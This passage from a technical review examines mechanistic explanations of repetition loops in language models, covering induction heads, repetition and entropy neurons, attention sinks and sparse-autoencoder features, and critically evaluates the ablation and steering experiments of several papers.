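Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, claiming that induction heads are a key driver of loops. They withdrew the paper in December 2025, commenting "Need to be refined", so its results are provisional at best. (This is a different group from the Wang, Li and colleagues who edited neurons for machine translation.)

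In this account, toxicity is the tendency of induction heads to dominate the output logits during repetition, so much that other heads effectively stop contributing. The 2% of heads that score highest on synthetic copying tasks count as induction heads. A toxicity ratio measures how far these heads dominate, and the threshold for calling them toxic is 0.65.

A high ratio doesn't show that the heads cause the loop. When a text has repeated itself several times, the repeated token is usually the best prediction, and induction heads supply it. They would dominate just as much in a model processing a song's chorus, even if it then went on to the next verse.

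Wang and colleagues also weaken the heads, by multiplying the output of each one by

$$\frac{1}{\log(t + c)}$$

where $t$ increases as the output gets longer and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 2$ and natural logarithms, the factor is 0.91 at $t = 1$, 0.22 at $t = 100$ and 0.16 at $t = 512$. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, by asking it to repeat a word a given number of times.

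They report that the rescaling controls repetition while raising perplexity on stories, technical writing and dialogue only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25. Halving the heads' output raised it to 2.31. But the main result is inconsistent. In the text, they claim accurate counts up to 512 repetitions, while the results table lists 118.9 tokens for a target of 512. They also name $c = 2$ as the best setting in one place and $c = 10$ in another.

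The reported effect of $c$ is also puzzling. Setting $c = 1$ reportedly suppressed repetition too little, and $c = 10$ restricted the heads too much. At $t = 1$ the two settings give very different factors, 1.44 and 0.42, so $c = 1$ strengthens the heads at first. By $t = 512$ the factors are within 0.3% of each other. If $c$ matters as much as reported, its effect must come from the first few dozen tokens, long before a 512-word repetition becomes severe.

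The task is a poor model of a natural loop. When a user asks for a word 512 times, repeating it is correct, and the model fails only by stopping too early or too late, so the experiment tests counting and stopping more than the tendency to fall into a loop. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their copying tasks may not reflect natural repetition, and that weakening induction heads could harm in-context learning.

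After the withdrawal, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make models generate excessive text, still presents the theory as an explanation of repetition but adds no new evidence for it.

### Induction heads and pattern recognition

Better experiments on induction heads exist, but they concern in-context learning rather than repetitive text. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and scored each head by how strongly it attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

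They then ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads, replacing each head's output with its average over 500 samples of ordinary text. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In a further experiment, they only stopped the heads from attending to tokens that had followed ones similar to the current token. This attention knockout removes the proposed copying step but leaves the rest of the head working.

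In one of their tasks, Repetition, the prompt shows four-letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they alternate two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. The model has to label a new sequence, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The results below are for prompts with ten examples.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 3% of induction heads ablated | Only their induction attention blocked | Random 3% of heads ablated |
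|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |

In Llama-3-8B, ablating about thirty heads lowered the model's performance almost to chance, and blocking the heads' attention alone caused most of that drop. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the attention did more damage than removing the heads. Both results suggest that these heads matter because of which tokens they attend to, as expected from the two-head circuit.

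The heads also do more than copy exact tokens. In another task, Crosbie and Shutova had the model classify pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal, and kept the same pairing out of the examples. Ablating the top 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B cut accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while ablating random heads left it at 98.3%. If induction heads can match by category, they might help sustain loops in which the wording varies slightly, which a strict copying rule could not explain.

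However, Crosbie and Shutova measured classification accuracy. They did not test whether ablation ends a loop, and recognising that X H X H repeats is different from being unable to stop writing it. They also point out that this kind of ablation can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

Their results show that removing induction heads to stop repetition would also make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, ablating induction heads equal to 1% of all its heads removed 63.8% of the benefit it got from examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* examines the same trade-off by ablating both induction heads and repetition neurons.

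### Repetition without induction heads

Some loops need no copying heads. Consider a program that looks only at the last word and always writes the word that most often follows it. Because its vocabulary is finite, it must eventually repeat a word unless it stops, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. Older recurrent networks, which had no attention heads, also produced repetitive text. It therefore remains an open question whether induction heads are necessary for loops in present-day transformers.

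An independent researcher's experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, suggests that induction heads are not necessary for every kind of repetition. The researcher noticed that ablating these heads changed the top prediction after "The capital of India is" from "home" to "India", a word already in the prompt. To test this more widely, the researcher measured local repetition, roughly how often a token recurs within a window of about 20 tokens. Ablating the top six induction heads in GPT-2 Small raised the score by 0.31 on average, while ablating other heads lowered it by only 0.02.

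Ablating a single head usually made no clear difference. The increase peaked with about four heads ablated, then fell as more were removed. GPT-2 Medium showed a similar increase. The researcher suggests that induction heads help the model generalise, and that without them it makes cruder predictions.

The only source consulted for these results is a short forum post by someone who is learning interpretability methods and invites criticism. The comparison with other heads makes it less likely that the effect is general damage from losing any six heads. In a second check, pasting the original activations back into the ablated model removed 96.5% of the increase. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because restoring what an ablation took away should undo its effect almost by definition.

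The measure is a bigger problem, because a token such as "the" can recur several times within 20 tokens of good prose, and a higher score doesn't mean that the same sequence returns at regular intervals. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that small, old models can become more repetitive without their induction heads. It provides little evidence about whether a newer model could repeat a 30-token sentence exactly without them.

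Another way to test whether induction heads are necessary for repetition is to train models with less incentive to copy. Zhang and colleagues describe a method called HAPAX, which excludes from the training loss any token that an induction head could predict, so learning to copy those tokens doesn't reduce the loss. If models trained this way still fell into exact loops as often as other models, that would be strong evidence that induction heads aren't necessary for such loops. A drop in looping would be harder to interpret, because the change in training affects the whole network.

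There is also evidence that having earlier text to copy is not enough to make a model repeat it. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) study models asked to repeat a single word in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. The models often fail and drift into unrelated text, although every earlier copy gives an induction head something to match. They link the failure to attention sinks, the tendency of heads to give the first token disproportionate attention. A one-word cycle may be a special case, since every position looks much like the next.

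### Heads that oppose copying

Some attention heads work against repetition. *Copy Suppression* (2023) analyses a head in GPT-2 Small whose main role is to lower the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared in the text. For example, if earlier components raise the logit of a second "driveway", this head attends to the first "driveway" and lowers that logit. The paper supports this account by examining the weights that determine where the head attends and what it writes. Some of the findings also hold in larger models, but the mechanism there is not yet understood.

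The probability of a repeated token therefore depends on the balance between heads that promote it and heads that suppress it. Strong induction heads need not produce a loop if suppression is also strong, and a loop could start because suppression weakens while the induction heads behave as usual. Ablating induction heads also reduces the activity of suppressing heads, which have less copying to counteract. This is one way later components can partly compensate for an ablation. A fair test would record both kinds of head before and after natural loops begin, then restore the suppressing heads to their earlier activity and check whether the repetition stops.

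## The view that heads detect repetition and neurons amplify it

Repetition may also come from heads and neurons acting in sequence. On this view, induction heads find the token that followed the same text earlier and write it into the residual stream. Their output activates repetition neurons, which make that token overwhelmingly probable.

This view is the most direct proposal for a combined circuit because it specifies both kinds of component and the connection between them. Evidence that heads and neurons each matter does not establish that connection, since they could contribute independently.

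### Heads and neurons layer by layer

Hiraoka and Inui first compared attention heads and neurons in texts where Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B had looped. They looked for induction heads and what they call self-finding heads. In the text a b c d e c d e c d e, the next token should be c. At the final e, an induction head attends to an earlier c that followed an e, while a self-finding head attends to an earlier e. Hiraoka and Inui counted a head as one of these types if its total attention to the relevant tokens exceeded 0.5 once the repetition was under way.

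An induction head finds c and can copy it, while the output of a self-finding head can indicate that e has occurred before but not what should follow. A neuron that only detects repetition could therefore rely on self-finding heads, but continuing the loop requires something like an induction head.

In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons and induction heads share two peaks, and self-finding heads also peak at one of them. In Pythia and LLaMA, the neurons and induction heads did not align strongly, but some early peaks in the neuron counts coincided with peaks in self-finding heads. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that early repetition neurons respond to self-finding heads and that later ones have other roles.

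Counts of heads and neurons per layer can show whether a connection between them is possible, because a head affects only neurons that the model computes after it, but they can't show that the connection exists. In Gemma-2B, induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. Hiraoka and Inui present this as a mismatch, but a circuit in which heads feed neurons could produce the same pattern. Peaks in the same layer would be no better evidence of a connection. In Pythia, a head can't even affect neurons in its own layer, because each layer computes its attention and its MLP in parallel.

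### Removing heads and neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui used ablation instead of counting. They worked mainly on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons in 32 layers, and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. They chose the neurons by how much their activation rose after natural loops began, and the heads by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens.

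They then tested the model on five classification tasks adapted from Crosbie and Shutova, again with the labels "Foo" for a pattern and "Bar" for anything else. Three tasks used letter patterns, which were alternating letters in the Repetition task (X H X H), a repeated ending (V D D D) and symmetry around a middle letter (X B V B X). The other two, WordSeq 1 and 2, used pairs of words.

Crosbie and Shutova drew the "Bar" word pairs from a single relation, such as furniture and profession, so both classes had a pattern. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui instead mixed four relations in the "Bar" class to make it closer to noise. They measured recall, the share of sequences in a class that the model labels correctly, separately for pattern and non-pattern sequences.

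One experiment zeroed 250 repetition neurons at a time in the first, middle or last fifth of the layers. A separate experiment removed the top 3% of induction heads (31 heads). The table shows the change in recall on pattern sequences with ten examples in the prompt.

| Task | 250 middle neurons | 250 late neurons | Top 3% of induction heads | Random 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.038 | −0.434 | −0.767 | −0.025 |
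| Recursion | −0.022 | −0.559 | −0.771 | −0.029 |
| Centre-embedding | −0.070 | −0.680 | −0.754 | −0.002 |
| WordSeq 1 | −0.015 | −0.380 | −0.531 | −0.025 |
| WordSeq 2 | −0.052 | −0.593 | −0.632 | −0.051 |

Neurons in the first fifth of the layers had almost no effect. The late neurons and the induction heads had large effects, even though the experimenters had selected them without using these tasks. Neurons that become active when a model loops therefore also affect how it labels X H X H.

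Hiraoka and Inui had earlier suggested that intermediate neurons detect the repeating pattern and last-layer neurons replicate it. If so, removing the intermediate neurons should have badly impaired recognition, but this did not happen. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui say that the result runs counter to the suggestion, and propose that later layers can compensate for the loss. Yet in their conclusion they describe the same experiments as revealing intermediate detectors and final replicators. The classification results give little support to that description.

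The paper's text also mistakenly says that recall collapses when three or more heads are removed. The losses it quotes match those in the results table for 3% of heads.

### A shift from one label to the other

The drops in recall exaggerate how much the model lost. Zeroing the late neurons on the Repetition task lowered recall by 0.434 on pattern sequences but raised it by 0.218 on the others. The model answered "Bar" more often, regardless of the sequence.

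Since the two classes are equally large, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two changes in recall:

$$\frac{-0.434 + 0.218}{2} = -0.108$$

A 43-point drop in recall corresponds to an 11-point drop in accuracy. Across the five tasks, zeroing the late neurons lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points, and removing the heads lowered it by 19 to 31 points.

The shift towards "Bar" could reflect a loss of pattern recognition, but it could also occur if the ablation simply made the word "Foo" less likely. In the sample prompts, "Foo" always marks the pattern, so both explanations fit the result. Swapping the labels would separate them, because a loss of pattern recognition should then push the model towards "Foo".

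Removing 1% of the heads, about ten, shifted the answers the other way. On the Repetition task, recall fell by 0.025 on pattern sequences and by 0.444 on non-pattern sequences. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui conclude that losing 1% of the heads does modest harm and losing 3% destroys pattern recognition. But accuracy fell by 23 points with 1% removed and by 31 points with 3% removed, so removing ten heads did about three quarters as much damage as removing thirty-one. Removing the larger number mostly changed which label the model gave more often.

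### Does the joint ablation show a cascade?

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui next removed the 31 heads and the 250 late neurons together. Recall on pattern sequences fell by over 90% on three of the five tasks, with a maximum drop of 96%. Removing random heads and neurons together barely changed recall. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B also did worst on pattern sequences when both groups were removed.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui infer from this a "sequential, cascade mechanism" in which the heads first find the pattern and their output then activates the neurons that make the model repeat it.

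A strict cascade, in which the heads affect the answer only through these 250 neurons, is incompatible with their own result. If the cascade were strict, removing the heads would make no difference once the neurons were fixed at zero, and the joint loss on the Repetition task would be 0.434, the same as for the neurons alone. But ablating both did more damage than ablating either alone. Some of the heads' effect must therefore bypass these neurons, either through other neurons or directly to the logits.

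A looser cascade survives this objection. Other heads may also help detect the pattern, and other neurons may help amplify it, so that each ablation cuts only part of one stage. If the heads pass on 20% of the normal signal and the neurons amplify what they receive half as much as usual, 10% is left. Writing $R_0$ for the original recall, and $R_N$ and $R_H$ for recall without the neurons and without the heads, the surviving fractions multiply:

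$$R_{\text{chain}} = R_0\cdot\frac{R_N}{R_0}\cdot\frac{R_H}{R_0} = \frac{R_N R_H}{R_0}$$

Alternatively, there may be no edge at all. The heads and neurons could support the answer by separate routes, in which case their losses add up until no recall is left:

$$R_{\text{parallel}} = \max\big(0,\; R_N + R_H - R_0\big)$$

To compare the two we need $R_0$, which Doan, Hiraoka and Inui plot in a graph. Their tables list only the changes. We can't use the 91.3% that Crosbie and Shutova report for their version of the task, because it is an accuracy over both classes and comes from the older Llama-3-8B. Recall can't be negative, so $R_0$ must be at least 0.767, the larger of the two drops. In the table we assume $R_0$ is 0.95, which makes $R_N$ 0.516 and $R_H$ 0.183.

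| Assumed arrangement | Recall with both removed | Drop in recall | Drop as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads act only through the 250 neurons | 0.52 | 0.43 | 46% |
| Chain, with each stage partly cut | 0.10 | 0.85 | 90% |
| Two separate routes | 0.00 | 0.95 | 100% |

The reported losses of over 90%, and at most 96%, fall between the last two rows. If $R_0$ were 0.91, the chain would predict a loss of 92%, well within that range. If the reported percentages are points of recall rather than shares of the original, the chain predicts slightly too small a drop on this task, at most 0.87 even from perfect recall. That would favour separate routes a little, but the formulas are too rough for such a small gap to decide between the two. The model's answer depends on which label has the higher logit, so recall need not fall in proportion to the signal behind it.

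The ablations were also too strong to tell the arrangements apart. Removing the heads alone leaves a recall of about 0.18 in this example, so almost any further damage brings it close to zero. Weaker ablations would be more informative. If removing either the heads or the neurons halved recall, removing both would leave a quarter of the original recall with a chain and none with separate routes.

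Even then, the experimenter would be inferring the heads' effect on the neurons from a score based on the model's output. Ablating the heads and recording whether the repetition neurons become less active would measure this effect more directly, but no one has done so yet. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui acknowledge that they labelled the neurons based only on changes in performance, and they recommend tracing activations or using causal mediation, which measures how much of one component's effect passes through another.

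### The separate test on generated loops

The joint ablation also tested the labelling of short sequences, not loops. To study loops, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui collected 100 texts in which greedy decoding had led to repetition. They ablated either heads or neurons from the onset of repetition, but did not report ablating both together.

Removing the late repetition neurons cut the number of repetitive texts by up to 40%. Removing the top 3% of induction heads also cut the number sharply, but removing random heads reduced it somewhat too. Some of the reduction may therefore come simply from disturbing the model, a problem that also arose with the random edits to Gemma 4.

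When Doan, Hiraoka and Inui removed more than 3% of the heads, repetition increased again. They take this to mean that only a small subset of heads is responsible. That would explain why removing more heads stops helping, but not why it increases repetition. If heads detect repetition and neurons amplify it, removing more heads should weaken the signal to the neurons or leave it unchanged.

General damage to the model is a more likely explanation for the rebound. On the classification tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave broken outputs when more heads were removed, and a badly damaged model may repeat itself for reasons unrelated to copying. The rebound also resembles the result in GPT-2 Small, where local repetition rose after a few induction heads were removed. Checking whether the returning loops copy long sequences exactly or repeat only a word or two would test this explanation directly.

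Zeroing the middle neurons reduced repetition in generated text but hardly affected the classification tasks. So loops and pattern labelling seem to depend on partly different neurons, which is another reason not to assume that the joint result on labels would hold for loops.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui recommend removing middle repetition neurons rather than late ones or induction heads, because removing either of those harms in-context learning. They tested this on sentiment classification and on translation into English from Czech, German and Chinese. With five examples in the prompt, LLaMA-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.889 on sentiment classification (1 is perfect). The score was 0.896 without the middle neurons and 0.857 without the late ones.

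Zeroing the middle neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered its translation scores by at most 0.8 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Zeroing the late neurons lowered them by 3.6 to 12.0 points. The other two models did not show the same damage. Without its late neurons, Qwen2.5-7B improved by up to 2.9 points when the prompt contained no examples, and LLaMA-2-13B stayed within a point of its original scores. This harm may therefore be specific to LLaMA-3.1-8B.

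The translation results support the claim that removing the middle neurons is mostly harmless, but not the claim that it makes translations less repetitive. Less repetitive translations would have a higher share of distinct word pairs, but removing the middle neurons slightly lowered that share in LLaMA-3.1-8B's translations, by 0.003 to 0.005. Removing the late neurons lowered it by up to 0.07.

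### Induction heads that activate neurons in GPT-2

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on GPT-2 Small that measured the kind of effect the joint ablation left out. The paper studies entropy neurons, which control how confident a model is in its prediction. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. These neurons are in the last layer, and their output vectors are large but have almost no direct effect on the logits.

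They work through normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final residual stream by dividing it by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Leaving out constant terms, the logits are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the final stream, $\bar{x}$ is its mean and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. In GPT-2 Small, $W_U$ nearly ignores about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely into those dimensions. It adds next to nothing to $W_U x$, but it makes $\sigma$ larger, so every logit shrinks by the same factor.

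For example, if there are only two candidate tokens and the repeated one leads by 5 logits, its probability is 0.993. If an entropy neuron multiplies $\sigma$ by 2.5, the lead shrinks to 2 logits and the probability falls to 0.881. The repeated token is still the most likely, so greedy decoding still picks it. But top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would now keep the other token as a candidate.

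Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of web text, each 100 tokens long, and repeated each one to make a 200-token input. In the second copy, the model's predictions became more accurate and more confident, and four of the six entropy neurons they tracked changed their activation substantially. They then capped individual neurons' activations at their average in the first copy. Capping neuron 2378 in the last layer cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, which means the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

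They next tested whether induction heads drive this neuron. A head often attends to the first token of the text when it has nothing to match, so they disabled the three strongest induction heads by forcing them to attend there all the time. Disabling one of them, in layer 5 (counting from 0), substantially reduced the neuron's activation. Disabling either of the other two alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the neuron close to its level in the first copy. As a baseline, they disabled heads from the same layers that also tend to attend to the first token but don't match repeated text.

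This is the type of causal link that the cascade requires, from induction heads to a neuron on repeated text. The link may be indirect, because several layers separate the heads from the neuron and other components in between may relay the signal. Path patching could separate the direct connection from the relayed ones. Stolfo and colleagues have preliminary evidence that entropy neurons respond to a signal from induction heads that induction has occurred.

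However, the neuron lowers the model's confidence in the repeated token, so it dampens repetition, whereas in the cascade it would amplify it. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging, which makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

Neuron 2378 is in the last layer, where Hiraoka and Inui found the most repetition neurons, and it too becomes more active when text repeats. Selecting repetition neurons by activation alone could therefore include neurons that oppose the loop, and zeroing those would make the loop harder to leave. It is not known whether this happens in Gemma-2B or LLaMA-3.1-8B, but computing both kinds of score for the same neurons could settle it.

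The experiment used a small model, and each input contained only one repetition, which the researchers typed in, so it does not show what the heads and neurons do after fifty cycles or in text that begins to repeat on its own. If the neuron's activation stops rising while the logits for the loop token keep growing, the damping would become less effective as the loop continues.

### A circuit that makes models stop repeating

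Yona and colleagues found that attention and neurons also work together to create attention sinks, which they link to failures to repeat a single word. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer marks the first token. The mark triggers a neuron in the next layer's MLP, and that neuron adds very large values to the residual stream at the token's position. Those values attract attention in later layers.

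A long run of one word sets off the same process by mistake. In the first layer, an attention head's output is a weighted average of one vector per token. If $k$ different tokens come first and a single token then repeats, the output at the last position is

$$\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j v_j \;+\; \Big(\sum_{j>k}\alpha_j\Big)v$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention to position $j$, and $v$ is the vector that every copy of the repeated token contributes. The position of a copy affects its weight but not its vector. As the copies accumulate, they take nearly all the attention. With five earlier tokens, 500 copies and equal weights, the copies get 99% of it, and the output is almost exactly $v$. A token at the very start of a text has only itself to attend to, so its output is also $v$. The first attention layer therefore can't distinguish the five-hundredth "poem" from a "poem" that opens the text.

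Yona and colleagues confirmed this convergence in LLaMA-2 with words such as "cat" and "dog". Zeroing the neurons that contribute most to the sink reduced the unusually large values at both the first token and the repeated ones, so the same neurons are responsible in both cases. They found similar mechanisms in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. They used a new kind of attack to show that runs of similar but not identical tokens can also trigger the sink.

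The evidence here covers both stages. The first attention layer's output explains why the model treats repeated tokens like a first token, and the ablation shows that particular neurons turn this into an abnormal state. These neurons then affect later attention, so the circuit runs from heads to neurons and back to heads. A proposal in which information flows only from heads to neurons to the output would leave out this last step.

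This circuit makes the model stray from the repeated word, so it can't sustain a loop. The derivation also doesn't apply to longer cycles. When "I love oranges ." repeats, the average in the first layer mixes the vectors of four different tokens and doesn't converge on what any of them would produce alone. The mechanism may help explain why models sometimes drift out of one-word repetitions, but it doesn't explain why they stay in loops of whole sentences.

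### Neurons that respond to duplicate tokens

Some neurons in GPT-2's first layer activate when the current token has already appeared in the text. These duplicate-token neurons must get their information from attention heads in the same layer, because no earlier component moves information between positions. A head that attends to identical tokens, as Hiraoka and Inui's self-finding heads do, would provide this information.

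Duplicate-token neurons could be the first step in detecting a loop, but they also respond to repetition in normal prose, where words like "the" recur constantly. In a loop, every token is a duplicate and the duplicates return in the same order, so a later component would have to combine signals from many positions to recognise the loop. One way to look for that component is to suppress the duplicate-token neurons during a natural loop and see which later neurons become less active and whether the loop ends.

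## The view that repetition is carried by features spread over many neurons

A model could recognise a loop using many neurons that each contribute a little to a direction in activation space that represents "this text is repeating". Researchers call such a direction a feature. If repetition works this way, a search that ranks neurons one by one will find only scattered parts of the feature.

### Three features in two neurons

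According to the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, models encode more features than their activations have dimensions. This is possible because the directions that represent features do not have to be at right angles to each other.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: repetition ($R$), names ($N$) and dates ($D$). It can give them directions 120° apart:

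$$R = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad N = (-0.97,\ 0.26), \qquad D = (0.26,\ -0.97)$$

The two numbers are the activations of the two neurons, which can be negative in models such as Llama and Gemma. Neither neuron represents only repetition, since both also respond to names and dates. A later component can still detect repetition by taking the dot product of the activations with $R$. The result is 1 if only $R$ is present and −0.5 if only $N$ or only $D$ is present, and the component can set negative results to zero.

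The scheme works only if few features are active at once. If $N$ and $D$ are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the activations cancel out.

Zeroing the first neuron while $R$ is active leaves $(0,\ 0.71)$. The reading for repetition falls to 0.5, and a false reading of 0.18 appears for names. If real models work like this, ablating a few neurons will only partly weaken repetition and will disturb unrelated behaviour.

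The example also shows why neuron rankings might differ between loops, as they did in Gemma 4. The repetition feature contributes the same amount in a loop of names as in a loop of dates, but the activations are $R + N = (-0.26,\ 0.97)$ for names and $(0.97,\ -0.26)$ for dates. As a result, the second neuron looks important in the loop of names and the first looks important in the loop of dates.

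Unstable rankings are therefore expected if repetition is a distributed direction, but they don't prove that it is, because they would also appear if loops of names and loops of dates had separate mechanisms. To support the feature view, researchers have to find one direction that becomes active in loops on unrelated topics. Superposition is also still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several unrelated things even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

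### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find them. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

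ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activations, so the autoencoder learns to represent each vector with few features. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Researchers usually fix the length of these columns at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making the columns longer and the activations smaller.

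In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with $R$, $N$ and $D$ as its encoder rows and decoder columns would encode the vector $N$ as $f = (0, 1, 0)$ and reconstruct $N$ exactly.

Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection that Alibaba released for its Qwen models, includes autoencoders with about 64,000 features for the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Qwen3-8B. Only 50 or 100 of these features are active at any position.

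Research on repetition has mostly used autoencoders trained on the residual stream, to which both attention heads and neurons add their outputs. A feature found there may therefore combine outputs from both, so the residual stream is a natural place to look for a circuit that includes both heads and neurons.

### Repetition features in three models

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used published autoencoders to look for repetition features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

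They first chose the layers to search. They wrote eight prompts with repeated words and, for each prompt, picked one token that continued the repetition and one that did not. After "He hit Jack Jack Jack", for example, the two tokens might be "Jack" and "Jackson". They measured how strongly the residual stream at each layer favoured the repeated token, and kept the two highest-scoring layers in each model. All six selected layers are in about the last quarter of their model. The method captures only direct effects on the logits, so it would miss an earlier feature that works through later components.

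In those layers they activated one feature at a time while the model answered questions, by adding the feature's decoder vector $d_i$ to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \lambda d_i$$

This is called steering. The paper used $\lambda = 2$, which it describes as a multiple of the feature's original activation. The formula doesn't include that activation, so the steering strength is uncertain.

They counted a feature as a repetition feature if the resulting text had a repeat score of at least 0.4, a threshold based on human judgements of sample texts, and called all others "common features". They chose the score after testing several measures on 5,500 artificially repetitive texts. The paper gives a weighted formula, but its worked examples fit a simpler one, the share of words that repeat an earlier word. In one answer about the Vatican, 5 of the 31 words repeat an earlier word, which matches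 the reported score of 0.161.

The search typically found 10 to 14 repetition features for each layer and set of questions. Yao and colleagues then activated them together, or switched them off by setting their activation to 0.01. The table shows the average repeat scores for questions that ask for a list, such as names beginning with A.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Common features activated | Repetition features activated | Repetition features switched off |
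|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

On academic and everyday questions, activating the features also raised the score, to between 0.39 and 0.58. Switching them off lowered it by at most 0.03, perhaps because those answers already contained little repetition.

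The comparison with common features is weaker than it looks because Yao and colleagues defined common features as those that do not push the score above the threshold when activated. The small effect of activating them is therefore expected. Random directions of the same size would have been a better control.

Switching the features off is more informative, because it tests whether repetition depends on them. But changing the decoding rule often reduced repetition almost as much. On the list questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.28 with greedy decoding, 0.14 with top-p sampling and 0.13 with the features off. Yao and colleagues report no significant harm to the models, although GPT-2's perplexity on these questions rose from 8.70 with greedy decoding to 23.14 with the features off. Some rise is expected, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In one example, GPT-2 stopped repeating "The Godfather"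 as a famous song, but its new list included "Gone With the Wind" by Eminem.

### Repetition caused by the steering itself

The repetition features that recurred across question sets are described in terms of names, times and mathematics, not repetition. One feature in Gemma-2-2B, described as "phrases related to durations and periods of time", made the model answer a physics question with "period" dozens of times, mixed with "span", "time" and "duration".

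A simpler explanation is that steering adds the same vector at every step, so it keeps promoting the same words. Activating a feature for durations would then produce a stream of duration words even if the feature played no part in ordinary loops.

The choice of late layers makes this more likely. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated which tokens each feature promotes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that promote a cluster of closely related tokens rises from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last.

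Another of Yao and colleagues' examples is harder to explain this way. Activating a feature described as names of places or people made the model repeat the whole question "Can an object have a negative distance traveled? Why or why not?" A fixed vector can't specify the words of that question in order, so activating the feature must have triggered or released copying elsewhere in the model.

Even steering a model in a random direction can make its text more repetitive. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that random directions cut the variety of words by a third when they disturbed the residual stream as much as the paper's feature steering did. These interventions were large, so Yao and colleagues' may have had less effect, but a score based on repeated words would detect this loss of variety.

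The selection also depends on the steering strength. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering with a feature for coffee and health worked at a factor of 5 and broke the output at 8, while other features had no effect below 10. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the strength required for a feature depends partly on how close its direction is to those of other features. If $\lambda$ is the same for every feature, some may be classed as common only because the steering was too weak.

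A feature's description usually summarises the text that activates it, so it is a poor guide to what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes between what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and finds that features that mainly respond to a concept are relatively ineffective for steering towards it. A "names" feature might therefore affect repetition for reasons that have little to do with names.

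### Features that rise in natural loops

Steering can show that a feature is able to cause repetition, but not that it does so when a model repeats itself without steering. *Qwen-Scope* comes closer to showing this. The Qwen team collected texts in which a model had fallen into endless repetition on its own, and compared the feature activations at the first and last occurrence of each repeated token. Since the token is the same both times, the activation of a feature that only represents that token should change little.

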